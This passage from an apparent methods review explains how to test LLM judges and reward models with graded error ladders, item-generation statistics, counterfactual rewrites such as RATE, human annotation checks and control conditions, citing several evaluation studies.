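In a pilot study, the human rater reliably separated only six of the nine grades. The rater used the half-point grades less often than the others, and AI judges used them even less. A tester who made one version for each grade would therefore have about six distinguishable doses, and a judge that gave neighbouring versions the same score might be doing no worse than a person.

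Averaging grades from more raters makes them more reliable. In a later study of 519 answers, the reliability of one person's grade was 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement, and the average of three people's grades reached 0.85. For AI judges, the reliability was 0.37 for one and 0.55 for the average of two. AI judges also graded too harshly. A person reviewed 340 answers that AI judges had graded 2 and found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. If a tester relied on such judges to set the doses, many versions labelled as moderate errors would contain hardly any error.

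Merging grades changed Wang's results, though it seems an obvious remedy. He ranked the models by how quickly their errors became rarer as severity increased. When he merged the nine grades into seven, the new ranking correlated with the original at only 0.43, and with five grades the correlation was 0.16. Wang concludes that users must keep all nine. The result could also mean that the ranking is fragile, since it depends on distinctions that a rater could not make reliably.

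Severity can also be confounded with the type of fault. Of the mildest errors in the 519 answers, 71% were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications. Of the most severe, 14% were failures of recall and 39% were fabrications. A judge that reacts to grade 4 but not to grade 1 may therefore be reacting to fabrication rather than severity. A separate ladder for each type of fault would show whether this is the reason.

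### Ordered steps and equal steps

A severity scale or a nested list only puts versions in order. The step from grade 1 to grade 2 may be much smaller than the step from 3 to 4, so a drop of "0.4 points per grade" or a threshold at grade 2.4 is meaningless. A tester can still check how often the score falls from one version to the next, compute a rank correlation, and report the lowest grade at which the judge detects most faults.

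If the dose is a count of similar errors, the tester can estimate the average drop in score per error, fit a smooth curve and read off a threshold between two tested doses. The judge doesn't have to deduct the same amount for every error, since the test measures the shape of the curve. But what counts as one error has to stay the same at every dose.

*LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) used the more cautious analysis. Its judge scored another model's markings of power lines on drone photographs, which the researchers degraded at three levels of severity. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between the level and the average drop in score, which doesn't require the levels to be equally spaced. With only three levels, though, a perfect correlation is weak evidence. Three averages can be ordered in six ways, so a judge that scored at random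 would get the right order one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five levels.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), built a five-step ladder at EURECOM, a French research institute. They started with correct answers to 100 questions that people had typed into Google, and made the versions as follows:

1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer to give version A0.
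2. A parser marks the facts in A0, and the software leaves out any that share words with the question.
3. A language model ranks the remaining facts by importance, and the software keeps the top ones, for example the top 80%.
4. The software divides these into four groups, each with a mixture of more and less important facts.
5. A language model falsifies one group to make A1, a further group to make A2, and so on up to A4.

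Each version in the ladder keeps the errors of the one before. The researchers also tried to spread the damage evenly over the four steps, then measured how well various scoring methods tracked the steps. Pearson's correlation measures how closely scores follow a straight line and treats the steps as equal, while Kendall's uses only rank order. A score that falls by the same amount at every step would give −1 on both.

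| Scoring method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six prompted judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS, using GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Variants of RAGAS using open models | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

The two columns can differ even for a judge that always gets the order right. If the average scores for the five versions were 5, 2, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, Kendall's correlation would be −1 but Pearson's would be only −0.76. Such a judge would be good at spotting that an answer contained an error but poor at distinguishing a few errors from many.

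RAGAS, a software package for evaluating answers, did better than the prompted judges. It splits an answer into claims and compares them with the claims in the correct answer. The ladder falsifies a growing share of the facts, so part of RAGAS's advantage may come from measuring in the same unit. Its average score fell from 1 to about 0.2, roughly the share of facts the edits left intact. Prometheus 2, a model trained as a judge, had a much flatter curve. It marked down some correct answers and gave too much credit to false ones.

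One of the published examples shows why the steps are not equal. The question is "Who did the United States win its independence from?" Version A1 moves the Declaration of Independence from July to August, and A2 also changes the year. All versions up to A3 still correctly name British rule, and A4 changes it to Spanish rule. If the rubric scores whether the text answers the question, a judge should give nearly full marks up to A3 and a very low score to A4. If the rubric scores the share of correct facts, the score should fall at every step.

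Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may do different amounts of damage to different answers. For 20 questions, they had two raters compare the software's versions with a human expert's, without knowing which were which. The software's versions fitted the intended levels about as well as the expert's. However, the raters knew each version's intended level, so the check does not show that people would put the versions in the right order unaided or find the steps equal.

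### Number and spacing of the levels

*DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used two doses, minor and major, for many of its edits. DHP stands for "discernment of hierarchical perturbation", and the hierarchy consists of changes to characters, words and sentences. In news summaries, which averaged 340 characters, a minor edit deleted 10 characters at random and a major one deleted 50. In scientific summaries, which were more than twice as long, the numbers were 20 and 100. In both sets, minor edits therefore deleted about 3% of the text and major ones 12% to 15%. Other edits invented names, added grammatical mistakes or shuffled sentences.

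The benchmark compares each judge's scores only with its own, so the same test works for harsh and lenient judges. The judge scores 100 clean texts and their damaged versions separately. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the 100 score differences by size and adds up the ranks of the texts whose scores fell. The p-value is the probability of a sum at least this large if rises and falls were equally likely.

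Most texts get scores on several criteria, so each edit produces several p-values. Ten experts chose the criterion that each edit should affect most, and their votes became weights. If four experts chose coherence, one consistency and five fluency, the weights were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The *discernment score* D combines the p-values:

*p* = 1 / Σ(*w*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ), D = log₀.₀₅(*p*)

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j* and *p*ⱼ is its p-value. D is 1 when *p* is 0.05 and 2 when *p* is 0.0025, so higher is better. The weights help catch judges that detect a problem but deduct points for the wrong thing. In translation, Llama 3 8B had a much lower minimum score with the weights than without them.

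Most of the 12 models tested averaged above 1, but on scientific summaries, every model except GPT-4 Turbo fell below 1 on at least one type of edit.

D measures how strong the evidence of a drop is, not how large the drop is. If a judge lowers its score for every one of N damaged texts, the exact p-value is 0.5ᴺ. D is then 5.8 with 25 texts and 23.1 with 100, whether the judge takes off a tenth of a point or two points. Discernment scores can therefore compare judges on the same texts, but they cannot show whether a judge's penalty is large enough.

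The tester needs more doses to find where a judge's response begins. A smooth curve for a pass-or-fail judge typically has four unknowns: the threshold, the steepness, the zero-dose rate (how often the judge reports a fault when there is none) and the lapse rate (how often it misses even the largest fault). Estimating them takes at least four doses, and checking whether the curve fits takes a fifth.

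The doses should be closest together where the response changes fastest. Suppose the detection rate follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. If a judge detects the fault with probability *p* at some dose, the information one text at that dose provides about the threshold is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 at a detection rate of 50% but only 0.0475 at 95%, so one text at the 50% dose provides about as much information as five at the 95% dose. The tester still needs some texts at zero and at a very high dose, because they provide the best evidence about the zero-dose and lapse rates.

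Nobody knows in advance where the steep part of the curve is, so it makes sense to start with a small pilot at widely spaced doses, such as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 errors. For Judge B in the earlier example, whose score falls steeply only after the second error, the tester would then add versions with 3, 5 and 6 errors. Judge A reacts to the first error, so a set of doses for comparing both judges must also be closely spaced at the low end.

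### Item families

Psychologists face a similar problem when they need many test questions of known difficulty. In automatic item generation, a program produces the questions by filling in a template. *Radicals* are features that the designer expects to change the difficulty, and *incidentals* are surface features that should not. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) gives the example of a memory test in which people learn a list of numbers. The number of digits is a radical, because three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones. The particular numbers are incidentals, as long as the program excludes easy ones such as 222.

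A question with a fixed set of radicals is a *parent item*. The program varies the incidentals to produce an *item family*, a group of questions that should all be equally difficult. For a judge, the parent item might be "one wrong date in a 100-word summary", and its family might contain 50 such summaries about different events. Each dose on the ladder has its own family, so a result at that dose doesn't depend on the quirks of a single text.

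A radical need not be relevant to the scoring criterion. For example, a summary's length is irrelevant to its faithfulness, but a wrong date may be harder to find in a long summary, which would make length a radical in a test of error detection.

A feature that designers treat as incidental can still affect difficulty. Jahn and colleagues describe a test called figumem, in which people see 20 symbols in frames for a minute and then match each symbol to its frame. The radical is how similar the figures look, and the incidentals include which symbol goes with which frame. People remembered 10 or 11 pairs on average at the easiest level and 9 or 10 at the middle level. But the predicted scores for two arrangements at the middle level differed by 1.1 pairs, about as much as the average scores for the two levels. A tester who used only one arrangement per level could have missed the effect of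 similarity or estimated it at twice its real size.

To measure such effects, a tester should show every participant the same incidentals. Giving each person a different set covers more variations, but then nobody can tell whether a low score means the arrangement is hard in general or only for that person. People get tired, so researchers who test them have to choose between covering more variations and using the same set for everyone. An AI judge can read hundreds of texts, so the tester can give every judge the same large set. The judge can also score each text again without remembering it, which helps to separate a weakness on a particular text from random variation.

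### Difficulty as a weighted sum

The *linear logistic test model* turns a list of radicals into a prediction. It extends the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. For a judge looking for faults,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − *b*

where *p* is the chance that the judge detects the fault, θ is the judge's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the text. The left side is the *log-odds*, which is 0 at 50% and rises as detection becomes more likely. In the Rasch model every text has its own difficulty. The linear logistic test model calculates the difficulty from the features of the text instead:

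*b* = *c* + *q*₁η₁ + *q*₂η₂ + …

Each *q* is the amount of a feature, each η is that feature's weight, and *c* is a constant.

Suppose one error in a 100-word answer has difficulty 0, lengthening the answer to 400 words adds 1, and a second error subtracts 1. A judge with ability 0.4 should detect a problem in 60% of short answers with one error, 35% of long answers with one error, and 80% of short answers with two. For long answers with two errors, the model predicts 60% again, because the added length and the extra error cancel out. A tester could estimate these difficulty weights from three of the four kinds of answer and predict the result for the fourth.

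Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, applied the model to computer-generated puzzles in which people continue a series of numbers. They expected five mental operations to determine difficulty, and all five were significant predictors. They also fitted the Rasch model, which estimates each item's difficulty individually. Comparing the two models is a useful check, because if the weighted sums differ greatly from the individual estimates, the designer has left out something that affects difficulty.

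The weights can also help a tester match different faults. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) describes questions that have different radicals but the same difficulty. Likewise, a tester could find a wrong date and a missing qualification that judges detect equally often and use them at the same level of a ladder, though one might harm a reader more than the other.

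### Two features at once

A weighted sum assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. A *factorial design* checks this assumption by testing every combination. Suppose the tester measures the fourth combination in the example and finds that the judge detects a problem in 72% of long answers with two errors, instead of the predicted 60%.

| | Short answer | Long answer | Cost of length in log-odds |
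|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 60% | 35% | 1.02 |
| Two errors | 80% | 72% | 0.44 |

Greater length lowers the log-odds by ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.35/0.65) = 1.02 when the answer has one error, and by ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.44 when it has two. The effect of length depends on the number of errors, which statisticians call an *interaction*. A tester who varied length only in answers with one error would conclude that long answers are a serious problem for this judge, while a tester who used only answers with two errors would think length matters much less.

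Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. If the judge had a separate 60% chance of noticing each error in a short answer, it would notice at least one of two in 84% of cases (1 − 0.4²). In long answers, where the chance per error is 35%, the same calculation gives 58%. The drop in log-odds from short to long answers would then be 1.35 with two errors, compared with 1.02 with one, even though the errors did not affect each other. In the table, the drop is smaller with two errors than with one, so independent detection cannot explain the result. Perhaps two errors in a long answer tend to contradict each other, which makes them easier to notice.

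Interactions also take a lot of data to detect. With 100 different texts in each cell, the standard error of the difference between 1.02 and 0.44 is about 0.44, so a difference of 0.58 could easily be chance. With 400 texts per cell, the standard error falls to 0.22. The number of cells doubles with each added two-level feature, so testers should cross only the features they have reason to think interact.

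Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, used a factorial design to compare people with models. They wrote Chinese descriptions of photographs and introduced one error into each, changing a person's age or gender, or the type or colour of their clothing. Every error changed a single character, so all the doses were equal when measured by number of edits. The 25 participants rated each description from 0 to 100, seeing it beside either the photograph or a correct description.

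People gave the lowest scores to gender errors, followed by errors of colour, age and type of clothing. On average, they rated colour errors 16 points lower than age errors, while GPT-4o rated the two about the same. A ladder that mixed these errors and counted them equally would have uneven steps, and the unevenness would differ between people and GPT-4o.

For people, the type of error also interacted with the presence of the photograph (p = 0.014). With the photograph, people lowered their scores for colour and clothing-type errors by about 6 points but hardly changed their scores for age and gender errors. ByteDance's model Doubao also showed an interaction (p = 0.004). GPT-4o did not (p = 0.677), and its scores fell by 28 to 34 points for every type of error. The evidence that GPT-4o differs from people here is mixed, because the main test used only eight photographs. The 95% interval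 for GPT-4o's interaction on colour errors is about −10 to +8 points, which just includes the human value of 7.6. The interval for clothing type excludes the human value.

### Item response models of judges

The models described so far predict whether a judge detects a fault. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a related model for scores on a scale, the graded response model:

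Pr(*Y* ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here *Y* is the score, and θ now stands for the quality of the text. Each βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of *k* or more. The discrimination α measures how sharply the judge separates texts on either side of that point. The researchers made small changes to each judge's prompt, such as typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and estimated α and β for each version.

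Separating these quantities distinguishes a strict judge from an insensitive one. A strict judge has high values of β and gives low scores, but it may still rank texts well. An insensitive judge has a low α, so its scores carry little information about quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that two essay graders whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed in strictness by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

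The researchers set two conditions for a consistent judge. First, the spread of estimated quality among texts with the same score had to stay nearly the same when the prompt changed. Second, at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to reflect differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. None of the seven judges met both conditions on every criterion.

Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised the second measure, reliability, from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95 on three dialogue criteria. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. A tester who sees no response to small doses should therefore check whether the scale has enough points to show one.

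A judge can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing, because the model estimates quality from the judge's own scores. If a judge counted words, the quality estimates would reflect length, and the judge's estimated reliability could still be high. Something similar may have happened with the judges of generated images. Their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. A dose ladder provides an independent check, because the tester knows how many faults each version contains. If the estimated quality does not fall as the tester adds faults, the judge is measuring something other than quality.

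## Changing one feature at a time and checking the edit

A tester knows the dose only if the edit changed the intended feature and nothing else, which is rarely possible with text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to make chat answers sound more negative without changing anything else. In one answer, vegetables that were "popular choices" became "unpopular choices". In another, a list of what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do became a list of what it is "unable to" do. These rewrites changed the facts along with the tone, so either change could explain a lower score.

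Length is no easier to change on its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that judges might overvalue: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In its example of a lengthened answer, the short version states that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also mentions 30 minutes of daily activity, resistance training and cortisol, and adds the word "may". A judge that prefers the long version could be rewarding the extra words, detail or caution.

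Some edits, such as replacing "3 May" with "5 May", come close to producing a true counterfactual pair because they change little besides the intended feature. But tone, clarity and confidence depend on words throughout a text, and a rewriter who changes many words will usually change other features too.

### Pairs written by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to write such pairs. The study tested classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative, which can pick up accidental associations, for example between a genre and good reviews. The workers revised each review so that the opposite label applied, keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One revision changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. A neural classifier trained on the original reviews labelled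 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, little better than guessing. After training on both originals and revisions, it labelled 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the revisions correctly.

Two workers revised each review, and the places they edited overlapped by only about a quarter. The overlap was 42% in the shortest reviews and 16% in the longest. A text therefore has many counterfactual versions, and a judge's response may depend on which one the editor wrote.

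Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, preferred to have a dataset's makers edit its test items. The versions in a contrast set usually have different correct answers. For example, a caption about two dogs becomes one about three dogs, which no longer matches the photograph. A model gets credit only if it is right about every version. Judge C, which gives every summary a 4, would get no credit on any set whose versions deserve different scores. About a week of one person's work produced 1,000 edited items.

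Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to look at a model's answers while they work, because their edits may drift towards that model's weaknesses. They also warn that a contrast set can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it works, since nobody can write every nearby version of a text.

### Pairs for measuring and pairs for training

The same kind of pair can also train a judge. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model then learns to prefer the better version. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model learns not to pick one for its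 style.

Before training, they keep only the pairs that an earlier reward model got wrong or was unsure about. This makes sense for training, because a model learns little from pairs it already handles, but the same filter would exaggerate the failure rate in a measurement. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 pairs wrong and is unsure about another 20 that it gets right. The filter keeps those 40 pairs, and the failure rate rises from 20% to 50%.

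An audit also needs pairs that differ from those used in training. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated version was always the worse one. The models' disagreement with people's preferences fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the test covered the same five features that the training pairs exaggerated, so the drop is weak evidence about any other feature.

### Rewriting twice

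Reber and colleagues accept that rewriting has side effects and try to cancel them. Their method, also called RATE, was designed for reward models and works as follows:

1. Take a text and note whether it has the feature of interest, such as politeness.
2. Have a language model rewrite the text to reverse the feature, so that a polite answer becomes blunt.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back, so that the blunt answer becomes polite again.
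4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the blunt version's score from the polite version's score.
5. Average the differences over many texts.

Suppose a polite answer has a reward of 2.0, its blunt rewrite has 1.2, and a second rewrite that makes the blunt version polite again has 1.5. Comparing the original with the blunt version suggests that politeness adds 0.8. But if the rewriter had changed only the politeness, the reward would have returned to 2.0. The missing 0.5 comes from something else, perhaps an example that the rewriter dropped the first time. Neither rewrite contains that example, so comparing them gives a corrected effect of 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3.

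Reber and colleagues call the 0.8 a single-rewrite estimate. They reserve "naive" for a cruder method that compares the average rewards of polite texts and unrelated blunt ones.

The researchers tested the naive, single-rewrite and double-rewrite (RATE) estimates on a problem where the true effect should be close to zero. They added typing errors to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel, and measured how much the opening vowel affected a reward model. When GPT-4o removed the opening vowel, it also corrected the typing errors, so one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. For this review, the single rewrite gives a vowel effect of −2, while the double rewrite gives zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates got worse as the researchers added more typing errors, while RATE stayed near zero.

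On ordinary data, the naive method found much larger effects of length than RATE did. Some of the "length bias" reported for reward models may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers.

### When the side effects do not cancel

RATE relies on an assumption about how the reward is built up:

*R* = *f*(*W*, *Z*) + *g*(ξ)

Here *W* is the feature, *Z* is everything that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is everything that rewriting may change by accident. Let ξ₁ be the state of these accidental features after the first rewrite and ξ₂ their state after the second. The difference between the polite and blunt rewrites is then

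*f*(1, *Z*) − *f*(0, *Z*) + *g*(ξ₂) − *g*(ξ₁)

The first two terms are the effect the tester wants to measure, and the last two cancel on average if both rewrites produce the same mix of side effects.

The formula for *R* adds the side effects as a separate term, so it assumes that they don't change the effect of politeness. Suppose politeness adds 0.5 to the score of a text with typing errors but only 0.1 to the score of a clean one. If the rewriter corrects the errors, RATE gives 0.1, which is right for clean texts but wrong for the originals. A maximum score can cause a similar problem. If rewriting improves both versions enough to earn 5 out of 5, politeness will seem to have no effect.

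The side effects must also be the same in both directions, as two of the published rewrites show. When GPT-4o had to make a request for clarification more positive, it answered the question instead. The second rewrite kept the answer, so most of the answer's effect cancelled out, and the estimate fell from 0.031 with one rewrite to 0.014 with two. In the criminal justice example, the negative version was false and the second rewrite made it true again. The reward went from 0.107 to 0.039 and back to 0.109. RATE therefore attributes a difference of 0.070 to tone, although the false statement may account for most of it.

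Side effects can also build up. Suppose each rewrite in the politeness example loses some detail, which lowers the reward by 0.25. The same three rewards, 2.0, 1.2 and 1.5, would then mean that politeness adds 0.55 to the reward rather than 0.3. A third rewrite, to make the response blunt again, would help to tell the two explanations apart. The reward should return to 1.2 if all the loss happened in the first rewrite, but fall to 0.7 if it happens every time.

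Bharadwaj and colleagues later applied RATE to both reward models and prompted judges, and asked three people to compare the answers in each of 100 pairs per feature. The prompted judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models strongly preferred lists, but so did people, so that preference isn't clearly a fault. These comparisons show where judges and people differ on the rewritten pairs, but they don't test whether RATE isolates the feature. The evidence for that still comes mainly from Reber and colleagues' own experiments.

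### Smaller edits

Changing less of the text can also limit side effects. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model first quotes the short passages in which a behaviour appears. It then removes the behaviour from one answer and adds it to another, making its edits around those passages. It is instructed to keep everything else, including mistakes, as close as possible to the original. *DynaCF* (2026) makes simple rule-based substitutions instead of rewriting freely. It discards versions that differ too much from the original, and in mathematics and code it also requires the numbers to stay the same.

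Side effects matter most at small doses. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several judges, proves a limit on the error from rewrites meant to change only an irrelevant feature. The limit rises with the size of the accidental changes and falls as the intended change gets stronger. Suppose rewriting alone lowers scores on the summary ladder by 0.1. That is a fifth of Judge A's half-point drop at one error but only about 3% of its drop at eight. Judge B doesn't react to a single error, but the 0.1 would make it seem to react slightly. Putting the clean version through the same rewriter removes most of this problem. Gharsallah and colleagues did this by paraphrasing the correct answer before falsifying it.

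### Deciding whether the correct verdict changed

An edit can change only the intended feature and still not belong in the test it is used for. Chen and colleagues designed *A Judge Should Know What Changed* around this problem. The scoring criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The damaging edits either widened a claim's scope or made the claim firmer without changing its scope. Control edits changed only the wording or layout.

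The models that wrote, checked and judged the texts came from separate families. The checking model had to confirm that the requested feature had changed, that the facts and formality had not, and that neither version contained a phrase such as "this study". The length could change by at most 10%. About 24% of the pairs failed these checks, mostly because of length.

Three annotators then read all 478 remaining pairs alongside the evidence. They saw the two versions in random order and didn't know which was edited or what any model's verdict had been. For each pair, they chose the version that claimed more than the evidence supported, or answered "neither" or "cannot tell". They also had to quote the words that overclaimed and say whether both versions stated the same facts. If the facts differed, the pair would test for factual errors instead of overclaiming.

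Before collecting any answers, the researchers decided to drop every type of edit for which agreement between pairs of annotators fell below 0.75. When two of three annotators agree and the third differs, only one of the three pairs matches. If every disagreement is of this kind, an agreement of 0.75 means that all three gave the same answer on 62.5% of items. The researchers used plain agreement because the usual correction for chance can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. For edits that made the wording more formal, plain agreement was 0.976 but the corrected figure was only 0.324.

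The table gives the results for each type of edit. An item was usable if most annotators gave the answer the edit was meant to produce. The last column gives the average over seven judges.

| Edit | Agreement | Usable items | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wider scope** | | | |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | 0.973 | 25 of 25 | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier | 0.958 | 31 of 32 | 44.5% |
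| Turn one observation into a general fact | 0.852 | 26 of 45 | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 0.857 | 34 of 42 | 29.9% |
| **Stronger commitment** | | | |
| Remove a condition | 0.867 | 33 of 35 | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | 0.948 | 49 of 51 | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | 0.851 | 48 of 58 | 21.0% |
| **Controls** | | | |
| Reorder clauses | 0.971 | 22 of 23 | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | 0.976 | 54 of 55 | 5.3% |
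| Change the formatting | 1.000 | 20 of 20 | 2.9% |
| Use longer phrasing | 0.689 | Dropped | – |
| Add a clause restating something | 0.404 | Dropped | – |

Annotators can agree that an edit failed, so high agreement doesn't show that it worked. They usually agreed about the edits meant to turn an observation into a general fact, but in many cases they agreed that the claim had not changed. A tester who checked only the level of agreement would have counted those cases as faults that the judges missed.

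### Padding that added claims

The two types of edit that failed the agreement bar were both meant to make a sentence longer without changing its claim. But the editing model often added phrases such as "as is well known" and "as is often observed", which claim something that the evidence may not support. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded items, most annotators saw a difference in the claims. Three rewritten prompts did not stop the model from adding such phrases. A program that rejected any text containing phrases from a fixed list reduced the share to 10.9%.

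The annotators still disagreed about the remaining edits. Some of these edits replaced a term with a fuller description, such as "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator usually thought this changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. The instructions hadn't covered this, so Chen and colleagues dropped both types of edit. As a result, their stability figure provides no evidence about length, one of the best-known influences on judges.

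Human annotation also mattered for the strengthened claims. In an earlier version of the study, an edit could enter the test only if the checking model classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 sound edits that removed hedges or otherwise strengthened a claim. It detected each change but rated it as unimportant. Keeping that rule would have left only faults that models detect easily, which is also a risk with SANE's checks. Chen and colleagues removed the rule, but the checking model still had to identify the type of edit, so the remaining faults may be slightly easier to spot than average.

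### Stable judges that missed overclaiming

Each judge graded on a scale. To turn the grades into verdicts, the researchers set a separate cutoff for each judge so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after the control edits.

At these cutoffs, average stability was 0.945 and average responsiveness was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that should have altered the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093. But Llama was one of the two most stable judges, at 0.979, so a tester who looked only at stability would have ranked it near the top.

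The judges detected 38.3% of edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that strengthened it, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. All seven judges detected widening more often, though for one the gap was only 0.3 points. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a gap below 10 points as a failed prediction. The estimate is above that threshold, but its 95% interval runs from 5.2 to 18.9 points, so the true gap could be below it.

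The size of the 0.121 gap depends on the mix of edits, since it was 0.149 among edits that lengthened a sentence and 0.073 among those that shortened it. Chen and colleagues call 0.121 a lower bound because the judges slightly favoured longer sentences and the edits that widened scope tended to add words, but that term is too strong. The two groups being compared also overlap, since judges noticed removed conditions more often than widened populations. The results for single edits are more useful to a tester, because a judge that misses four out of five removed hedges is a poor choice for checking scientific summaries, whichever group hedges belong to.

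The paper's abstract also reports that asking a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but according to the body, the researchers did not run that experiment.

### Had nobody measured responsiveness before?

Earlier work had measured both the stability of judges and their responsiveness, although Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, it had never measured responsiveness. Two years before that paper, Doddapaneni and colleagues had measured both with the damaging and harmless edits in FBI. *RM-Bench* (2024) had tested whether reward models could detect subtle errors and ignore differences in style. DHP, described above, had measured drops in score after damaging edits.

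The study added annotators who didn't know which version was edited, whereas Doddapaneni and colleagues' students compared each edited answer with the original. It also compared the judges at similar levels of stability and separated two kinds of overclaiming that a single error rate would combine.

### Labels that surface form gives away

Chen and colleagues think that researchers overlooked the weakness because judges can do well on common label sets without applying the criterion. Their surface predictors used word counts, counts of features such as digits and punctuation, or short character strings. Given both answers, the predictors matched 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench but only 54.7% in RM-Bench.

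In MT-Bench, this leak is about the same size whether a predictor reads answers one at a time or in pairs, though the paper argues that it is easy to miss when reading one at a time. The paper compares a score of 0.30 for single answers with 67.4% for pairs, but only the 0.30 is corrected for chance, so that 0 means guessing. With the same correction, the score for pairs is 0.348. In RewardBench and *RM-Bench*, the leak is smaller for pairs.

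*RM-Bench* probably leaks least because the same model wrote both the good and the bad answers, and each pair appears in three styles. At the other extreme, the predictors matched 99.6% of the labels in a set where each label depended only on how the answer had been generated. Counterfactual pairs can have the same weakness. If a language model rewrites only the damaged version, the model's typical phrasing marks that version as the bad one, and a judge could pick the right answer without noticing the fault.

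### A procedure for checking edits

The following procedure draws on these studies. It works for a series of increasingly damaged summaries and for edits that should make no difference to the judge's assessment.

1. Mark the words to change and write down what must stay the same. Make the edit by rule where possible, for example by replacing a date from a list. Use a language model only where a rule would produce broken sentences.
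2. Run simple automatic checks. Compare the length, numbers, names and formatting of the two versions. Reject phrases that add a claim, such as "as is well known", using a list that grows as new ones turn up.
3. Have a model from a different family list every difference between the versions. Discard a pair if the list includes an unplanned change. Don't let this model decide whether the planned change matters.
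4. Show the pairs to at least three people who know the subject. Put the versions in random order, mix harmless edits with damaging ones, and hide which version is the original. Ask which version is worse on the scoring criterion, allow "neither" and "cannot tell", and ask for the words that decided it. For a ladder, include pairs of neighbouring doses.
5. Calculate agreement and the share of usable items separately for each type of edit. Drop types that fall below a bar chosen in advance, and keep only the items on which most people gave the expected answer. If people can't tell two neighbouring doses apart, merge them or make the step larger.
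6. Try to identify the damaged version from its length, punctuation and formatting alone. With 200 pairs, a success rate above about 57% is unlikely to be luck. If the rate is that high, put the clean versions through the same rewriting process and try again.
7. If the edit required rewriting the whole text, rewrite it back and score all three versions. If the final version's average score differs from the original's by much more than the judge's normal noise, compare the two rewrites with each other. Read a sample first to make sure that the second rewrite didn't also reverse a change of fact.
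8. Publish the number of pairs dropped at each step, by type of edit. If people rejected half of the removed hedges but hardly any of the wrong dates, the remaining hedges have passed a stricter filter, and the two detection rates are not directly comparable.

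## Controls, repeated runs and sample size

Something other than the edit may have changed the score, even when the edit is clean. The judge may vary from run to run, favour the answer presented first, or react to the rewriter's style. All three can produce a difference at dose zero, and four controls help to separate these causes.

| Control | What the judge reads | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
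| Repeated run | The same text again | Random variation |
| Exact duplicate | Two identical answers, with a tie allowed | A preference without any difference |
| Swapped order | The same two answers in reverse order | A preference for a position |
| Sham edit | A rewrite that leaves the tested feature alone | A reaction to rewriting |

### Repeated runs on unchanged texts

A judge's verdicts can vary between runs even at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word and many testers expect verdicts to repeat exactly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four judges at this setting on Google's cloud platform. Each judge compared answers with a fixed reference answer, ten times per comparison. The chance that two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Differences in how servers batch requests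 and round numbers may be responsible, but the study did not test the cause.

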